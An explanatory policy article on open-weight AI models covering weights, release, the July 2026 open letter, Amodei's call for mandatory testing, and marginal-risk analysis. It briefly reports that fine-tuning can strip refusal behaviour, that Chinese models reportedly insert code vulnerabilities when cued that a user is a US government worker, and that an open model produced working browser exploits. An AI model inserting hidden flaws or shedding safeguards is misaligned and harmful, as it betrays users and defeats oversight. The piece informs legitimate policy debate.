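# Restricting open-weight AI models: the case against premature restrictions and the case for mandatory safety testing

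## What an open-weight model is and what release makes irreversible

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead keep the parameters of their leading models on machines they control, and the public reaches those models only through an app or a paid API. A developer can shut off access to a model it hosts, but it cannot recall parameters that others have downloaded. This difference is the starting point for two disputes among governments, companies and researchers: whether the state should restrict open releases of the most capable models, and whether every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before outsiders get access to it.

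### Weights, training, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. The training program then works through an enormous body of text. At each point, it checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights together, L(θ) is the error (the sum of −log p over the correct tokens), and η is a small step size. The newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains that, by the end of training, the weights encode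 grammar, facts and rules of thumb.

Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a finished model with a much smaller dataset, say a few thousand examples of legal drafting. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs even less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. For example, a block of weights might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. LoRA can write the correction as the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the block. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* estimates that such a job takes hours on a single high-end graphics processor, though the largest models need far more hardware. Fine-tuning can add a skill, but it can also weaken behavior that the developer trained in, such as refusing dangerous requests.

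Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. The usual aim is a smaller model that can do some of the same tasks with much less computing power, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this publicly in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 training examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Because distillation needs only outputs, outsiders can also distil a closed model by sending it many questions through the ordinary service, but the developer then has a record of the questions and can cut off the sender.

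### Degrees of access

The most limited access developers can give outsiders to a model is a hosted service, where users send text to servers run by the developer or a partner, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The developer keeps the weights, training process and infrastructure, and handles updates and security, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* describes.

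Some developers also offer fine-tuning as part of the service. A customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private variant and runs it for that customer. Because the customer never holds the file, the developer can screen the examples, test the variant and delete it if something looks wrong.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone with the hardware can run it without connecting to the developer, alter it and pass it on. The weights usually come with a licence. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon's licence for Ergo, which it released on 1 December 2026, lets people run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable use policy. The Beijing company Moonshot AI sets further conditions for its Kimi K3.1 Pro. A business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue that sells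 the model as a service must sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot can sue a cloud company that ignores this, but a licence does very little to restrain an anonymous user with a copy on a private server.

Full open source goes further and includes what others would need to study and rebuild the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for the parameters, the code and information about the training data. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) compares open weights to a frozen dinner and full open source to the cookbook. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition and found that none supplied the full data recipe. Exceptions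 include the OLMo models from the research institute AI2 and a Swiss national model, for which a public consortium published the weights, data and training code together.

A developer gives up control of a finished model once others can download the weights, whether or not it also publishes the data and code, which make the model easier to audit and reproduce. Developers can offer the same model in several ways or switch between them. According to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days, the company could still have changed the model or cancelled the release.

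### What a developer can do after launch

A company that launches a closed model can still correct its mistakes in several ways. The table shows what happens to each of these when other people hold the weights.

| Measure | On the developer's own service | On a copy that someone else runs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests | A separate program checks prompts and answers and blocks some of them | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to filter |
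| Monitoring use | The developer keeps logs and searches them for misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Banning accounts | The developer shuts out an abusive customer | The user needs no account with the developer |
| Patching | One change on the server reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version, but the old one still works |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer switches it off | The developer can delete its own download page, but copies remain |

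The developer of an open-weight model keeps all five powers over its own hosted version. Moonshot, for instance, can still ban a customer from its own service. But Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists more than a dozen other companies that run K3.1 Pro, and the banned customer can go to any of them. Each host decides what to filter and log, and someone with enough hardware can run the model themselves.

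Some safeguards against misuse are built into a model's weights. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, and an unmodified copy will usually still decline them after it is downloaded, but anyone who can change the weights can try to change that behaviour. Other safeguards, such as filters, usage logs, identity checks and account bans, are separate programs and procedures that the developer runs. These aren't included in the download, so a new operator who wants them has to set up equivalents.

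Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, and that the released model solved 81% of the problems in one of the company's internal hacking tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. By these figures, which come from Moonshot itself, the released model kept most of the skill.

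Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because they are easy to copy. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. At two bytes each, they fill about 5.6 terabytes, which would take about twelve and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. The copy works even if the original is taken offline. People also build new models from released ones, including more than 170,000 from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of figures from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. If Alibaba deleted all its Qwen files, it could not remove those versions from other people's machines.

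Someone who downloads a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, as IT之家 notes. Holding it in memory would take eighteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors, which have 80 gigabytes each. For now, this mostly limits private use of the very largest models to organisations that own enough hardware or can afford to rent it. But many open-weight models are small enough for a single machine, and hardware limits do not bring back copies that have already been downloaded. In practice, old models fall out of use as better ones appear, which is about the closest thing to a recall.

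Many users want a model that nobody can take away from them. On 12 June 2026 a US export order obliged Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities apart in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, uses the episode to argue for open models. He argues that a provider can close a service instantly, but nobody can stop a company from using a model on its own computers. The same property worries those who want restrictions, because it prevents developers from disabling dangerous copies, but any power to disable those would also let developers disable useful ones.

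### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI was the first large developer to draw public attention to its decision to withhold weights. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, and published only the smallest version, citing the risk of machine-written disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of Llama to researchers who applied for them, and in early March someone posted a link to the files on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. The leak showed that a developer can lose control of a model's weights even if it never intended an open release. The right-hand column of the table describes the developer's position after such a leak.

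In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems in long written steps, under a licence that allows almost any use. According to Mozilla figures reported by Business Standard, the release briefly brought open models nearly level with closed ones. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the federal government to create a supportive environment for open models, while leaving each developer to decide whether to release one.

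In August 2025, after running its own safety tests, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It came in two sizes, the smaller of which can run on a consumer graphics card. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), rated the larger one the most intelligent American open-weight model, but below DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

The lead among open-weight models has changed quickly since then. At the end of April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro shared first place, with DeepSeek V4 Pro just behind. All three had come out the week before, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the same month an open letter intensified the dispute over restrictions. Meta had turned away from open releases after Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025. It returned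 to them in August 2026 with a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised larger ones, Business Standard reported.

### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model on most general measures. The table shows the top eight models in Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* in late November, before Amazon released Ergo. The score combines nine tests of coding, office work, science and factual knowledge. The table lists both the total number of weights and the number used for each token, because most of these models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. This makes them cheaper to run than their full size suggests.

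| Model | Maker | Total weights | Active per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent (China) | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
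| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI (China) | 560 billion | 25 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |

Six of the eight are Chinese, and that count understates the Chinese share of the field. Most of the open models above 100 billion weights released by US developers in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which draws on an earlier Hugging Face report.

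Ergo has since taken first place among American open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the leading models on 3 December using another Artificial Analysis index, designed to put older and newer models on a single scale. K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo scored 323. The best publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The order below first place depends a good deal on who measures it. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beat K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6 on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which outsiders cannot check. K3.1 Pro won on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, the two public coding and office-automation tests for which Amazon gives a direct comparison. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that a separate index of agent tasks, where a model carries out multi-step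 work on a computer, puts Ergo fourth among open models and 32nd overall, only four points above Inkling 2 Small. Even Moonshot's lead looks different when ordinary users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows the older Kimi K3 slightly above K3.1 Pro in such a poll for the week of 16 to 22 November, though the gap was within the margin of error.

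## The July 2026 open letter, Anthropic's reply and the range of positions

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its 2.8 trillion weights by 27 July. Until then, people could use the model only through Moonshot's service, and demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that early independent rankings placed K3 third on Artificial Analysis' general index, second on a rival index from Vals AI and first on a leaderboard for web-interface code. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the strongest proprietary models. Froman and McGuire, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, cite a joint US-UK government assessment that put it about six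 months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that some US officials considered several measures against Chinese open models in 2025, that colleagues who wanted less regulation stopped all of them, and that Moonshot's K3 revived the effort. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that on 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He also said that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia processors in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a trade blacklist.

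Moonshot denied distilling other companies' models, and China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the charge in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The public evidence is mixed. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and that its prose resembles Fable's. But researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, thinks the timeline leaves little room for distillation from Fable 5 to have had any effect.

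The first to object were 179 American startups and founders, who wrote to Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to oppose a ban on foreign models (Thorbecke, *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*). They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Some commentators later confused this letter with the much better-known one that followed within days.

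### The letter of 24 July

On Friday 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first ever post on X to share a three-page open letter. The original document, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), carries 25 names:

- Chips, computers and cloud services: Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Dell Technologies
- Model developers: Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Reflection
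- Software and online services: Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx
- Model hosting and comparison: Hugging Face, Arena
- Investors: Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator
- Foundations and associations: the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, the American Innovators Network
- Mining: Mariana Minerals

The signatories first argue that open weights widen access, because a startup, university or public agency can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch. Such organisations can also save money by using small specialised models for routine work and paying for a frontier model only when a problem needs one.

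The signatories argue that if many firms can adapt and run the same model, suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications have to compete as well as model developers, which lowers prices and spreads the gains. They also argue that customers gain control, because an organisation can keep its data to itself, adapt the model, run it wherever it likes and keep what it has built when it changes supplier.

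The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still reject prohibition, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that open models let many separate teams find and fix vulnerabilities.

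The signatories also argue that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. In their view, outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and intruders can breach it. If society relies on a handful of closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can examine a model's behaviour, look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories compare this to open-source software, where they say transparency has proved that it can be more secure than secrecy.

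The signatories ask policymakers to distinguish distillation, a common technique, from theft. Developers routinely use one model's outputs to improve, evaluate or validate another. The signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but they want targeted legal and commercial remedies rather than broad limits on distillation.

At the end of the letter, the signatories ask government for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They don't define "premature" or name a capability or date at which a restriction would stop being premature, though they say that protections should respond to "real and demonstrated harms". They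 also don't mention China, Moonshot or K3. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that they were nonetheless defending the Chinese models that officials were about to act against (Sobolik, in *America's NIMBY Problem with China*).

### Google and OpenAI sign

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the first list of signatories. OpenAI signed before Google, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that both had signed by the end of the weekend of 25 and 26 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August. Microsoft's updated web version of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of 3 August, including Amazon, Intel, SpaceX and Siemens.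 Many of these companies sell products that benefit from cheap or free models.

OpenAI's signature was the most surprising. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness", but called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks. OpenAI had not explained how that framework would treat open models. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written that a world dominated by open weights could become "a dystopian hellscape". *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", but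 did not oppose a ban outright.

The New York Times later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. If that is right, OpenAI was working against what most readers took to be the letter's purpose. But it did not clearly break the letter's terms, since a company can oppose a general ban on open weights and still argue that restricting particular Chinese models is timely.

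### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Anthropic did not sign the open letter. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic released a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would address neither of the two dangers he describes. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for lasting military superiority or deep repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so whether Chinese companies publish other models hardly matters. His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have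 serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models may carry more of this risk because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the weights. But the people likely to misuse a model are seldom legitimate American businesses, so the ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

He asks for three other measures:

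- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling. More computing power generally produces more capable models, and China makes few advanced chips itself, so Amodei argues that it cannot overtake the United States without American ones.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei says it therefore lets Chinese developers get around part of the chip controls and come within a few months of the American frontier. He wants policies to deter it, whether or not the resulting model is open.
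- **Mandatory safety testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

Amodei's critics doubted that this left much room for open models. Mike Masnick wrote in his full headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good" (Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* supports the testing proposal but treats the distillation measure as an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open competitors. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does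 not support open-weight AI ban*, David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the company of using safety to defend its business model. Amodei denies that motive.

### Where the two texts meet and part

Amodei agrees with much of the letter. Both texts oppose a ban on open weights as a category and call for targeted legal and commercial measures against improper distillation. Both hold that open models widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, though Amodei limits the point about competition to "at least" some uses. They also acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them.

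The two sides agree less on this last point than they appear to. The signatories mainly worry that governments will treat ordinary distillation as theft, while Amodei mainly worries that governments will let large covert operations continue. Neither text explains how to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses of another company's outputs.

The signatories and Amodei directly contradict each other on safety. The signatories say that openness helps people develop safeguards and strengthens defence. Amodei rejects the claims that open models "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and considers the opposite at least as likely. He states the letter's claims more strongly than the signatories did. They say that defenders need comparable models, but not that defenders would gain more than attackers. The signatories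 discuss cybersecurity and never mention biology, while Amodei's main example is a pandemic virus. He fears that people with a capable model could quickly turn one into a weapon, while even the best response would take years.

The signatories and Amodei also disagree about when evidence should come. The signatories favour evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but they don't ask for either to be compulsory. They want protections tied to harms that have already been shown. Amodei wants developers to look for dangerous capabilities before release. This is probably the most important difference between the two texts, because nobody can recall released weights.

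Both texts leave several practical questions unanswered. The signatories do not define "premature", and Amodei gives no threshold for "sufficiently capable". He also does not say who would run the tests or what would happen to an open model that failed. Neither text contains a proposal for models whose weights are already public, which by the evening of 27 July included K3. Neither addresses whether a Chinese model might put hidden flaws into the code it writes for an American company, the main worry of several people who do want a ban.

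### The other positions

Froman and McGuire discuss a ban that would cover all Chinese models, open or closed, but not American open-weight models. It would apply to businesses, and individuals who downloaded a model would not face prison. McGuire cites evidence that Chinese models are more likely to insert vulnerabilities into code when given signs that the user works for the US government. He says further training might remove this behaviour, but nobody could confirm that by looking at the weights. He doesn't want to ban open models in general, and predicts that within a year they will face the same pre-release safety rules as closed ones.

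Sobolik asks the administration to consider banning Chinese open-weight models, partly because distillation is hard to track as it happens. He compares the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that Washington shut out of American networks. Senator Tom Cotton wants a narrower ban that covers only government agencies and their contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Cotton fears backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave, and thinks audits offer only limited assurance against them.

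Others want no new rules for open models. Sacks argues that the leading closed labs want the government to eliminate their open competitors. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) contends that AI policy keeps regulating the wrong thing. The White House ended up close to this position in practice. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, it turned from curbs on Chinese models towards making American ones more competitive, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Its voluntary AI framework, released in early August, left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The question of Chinese models therefore remained unresolved.

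A more cautious view is that the government should wait until it has better evidence. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August commentary in Just Security on Chinese models, lists restriction as the last step in its title. Uren also opposes an outright ban, because open models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful for cybersecurity. But he expects both Washington and Beijing to tighten control as the models become more dangerous, and doubts that highly capable open weights will continue to be released frequently.

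Mandatory testing has support outside Anthropic. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called for it the week before Amodei's statement. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring models from any country to pass tests before entering the American market, and allowing regulators to withdraw access if later tests find a flaw. It also notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body to oversee frontier models, similar to the one that regulates American brokers. Google signed the July letter, so at least one large signatory has a leader who sees no conflict between defending open weights and organised testing.

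The software engineer Jake Gold proposes the opposite of a ban. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) calls for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any AI model they offer to the public, though they could keep internal and research models to themselves. Gold was answering *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei had published the same day, 12 September 2026. It committed Anthropic to taking in evaluators from outside organisations and asked governments to require the same of every other frontier company. Gold wants to slow frontier development, and he believes every other kind of regulation will end up protecting the largest labs, because only they understand the technology well enough to help write the rules and can afford the lawyers to follow them. His law would have required Anthropic to publish Fable's weights on the day the model launched, and OpenAI to do the same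 with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Gold doesn't explain how anyone would contain a dangerous model once its weights were public.

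## How much risk a release adds, and when a restriction is premature

Whether a restriction is "premature", and whether a model is "sufficiently capable" to need testing, both depend on how much danger a release adds to a world that already has search engines, hacking tools and other AI models. Researchers call this addition the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

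An open model that only repeats what Wikipedia says about a disease adds almost no risk, however alarming its answers sound. The risk without the release is harder to estimate, because people disagree about what would happen instead. The developer might keep the model to itself or offer it as a hosted service, or a competitor might publish a similar model a month later. The marginal risk is different in each case.

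### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step procedure adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. One misuse they analysed is automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to search a program for flaws.

1. Identify the threat. Individual hackers, small groups and state-backed teams could all use a model to find flaws. The analyst has to specify which of them the analysis covers, because their skills and money differ.
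2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program malformed input until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing whether a system can withstand a break-in. They also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the defences that already exist. Defenders run the same tools on their own software, protect it in several layers so that a single flaw is not enough, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
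4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with an open model. They also made the comparison with a closed model. Its developer can monitor requests, but a security engineer and a thief may ask for the same thing, so monitoring could miss much of the misuse.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google was using them to explain what malware does. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
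6. State the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not upset the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same procedure led to the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop or phone. This had already happened many times, with documented victims. So there is no single answer to whether open weights are dangerous, even for models released in the same year.

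Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk. They also acknowledged that the framework has no method for weighing risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A related difficulty arises at the fourth step, because a model with a new ability has no record of misuse on the day of its release. An analyst who looks only for past cases will therefore always find the marginal risk low.

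### The case for caution, and the advice to monitor

A few months earlier, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had focused on future models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had brought substantial net benefits so far, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. But they expected developers to soon build some models whose release could do more harm than good, for example by helping people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

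Seger and colleagues mainly disputed the comparison with open-source software, which the signatories of the July 2026 letter also used. When a program's code is public, many people look for bugs, and a patch usually fixes what they find. Seger and colleagues expected this benefit to be smaller for AI models, partly because users can strip out safeguards and keep old versions, and partly because flaws in a model take a lot of time and money to study and are seldom simple to fix. Because others can alter a released model, a developer can't assume that results from tests behind its own filters will still hold after release, and testers also have to consider what the model could become once others modify it.

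Their recommendation was milder than a ban. They thought some models would be too risky to release "at least initially", but might become safe once society had better protections. Until then, developers could release them in stages or give researchers and auditors supervised access. Governments would have to enforce this where the stakes were high, since companies might not do it voluntarily. Kapoor and colleagues counted the paper's cyber analysis among the six incomplete ones.

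In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency looked at the risks that open weights add, leaving aside the general risks of AI, and concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of the weights.

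NTIA's 2024 advice against a restriction depended on the evidence, and anyone citing it today should include that condition. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, develop benchmarks that might justify action, and measure how long open models take to match leading proprietary ones. If the evidence warranted it, officials could then restrict access to models or reduce the risk in other ways, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reported that NTIA also wanted the government to keep track of a range of possible dangers, including unlikely ones, and admitted that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models.

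Much of the evidence behind these judgements is now out of date. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) got Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing. The experiment does not show how many people such attacks have harmed, but it removes one of the main reasons for calling the marginal risk low in 2024. The assumption that defenders will have better tools now depends largely on closed models staying ahead of open ones and on defenders getting access to the closed models. Several organisations have begun to measure that lead, as NTIA proposed.

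### When small additions add up

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it reasoned that another open-weight model already scored about as well in biology, so its own release would add only a little risk. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but if every developer uses the previous release as its baseline, small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

The marginal risk of a release is the expected yearly harm after it minus the expected yearly harm before it, so the marginal risks of a series of releases add up to the total increase in harm. Suppose a regulator approves any release that raises expected harm by less than 10%, and each release raises it by 5%. With one release a quarter, expected harm after three years would be 1.05¹², or about 1.8, times its original level, even though the regulator had approved every release.

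A regulator could instead compare each model with those available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. That would show the 80% increase, but it would exaggerate the effect of blocking the twelfth model. The first eleven are already on people's computers, so blocking the twelfth prevents only the 5% it would add. Comparing a model with the previous one is the right way to estimate the effect of a single decision. To limit the total, someone has to set a ceiling in advance, based on what a person could do with the model rather than on how it compares with the previous one.

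When two developers are about to release similar models, each can truthfully claim that its own release adds no marginal risk, because the other's model will be available anyway. If both act on this reasoning and publish, the capability spreads. Only a rule or agreement that covers both developers can prevent this.

The estimate of added risk also depends on whether a release is compared with open or closed models. An open release can add risk even when a closed model has the same dangerous skill, because the closed model still has its developer's safeguards. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those safeguards work. A fair comparison requires measuring how often they fail.

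The risk can also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1. Its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get around its refusals, and later fine-tuning can make it less safe. The framework therefore recommends triggers for re-evaluating the change in risk. Re-evaluation can warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model, but it comes too late to withdraw the current one.

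### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January.

Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag, and Epoch averaged the daily lags. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed model if the open one scored higher in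 at least 5% of these recalculations.

That standard is lenient because an open model can meet it while probably still being worse. When the researchers required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. They say the true gap may be larger, since closed labs don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may come from outside hosts running the open models badly.

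The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's evaluator of advanced models, published a separate estimate for cyber skills in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

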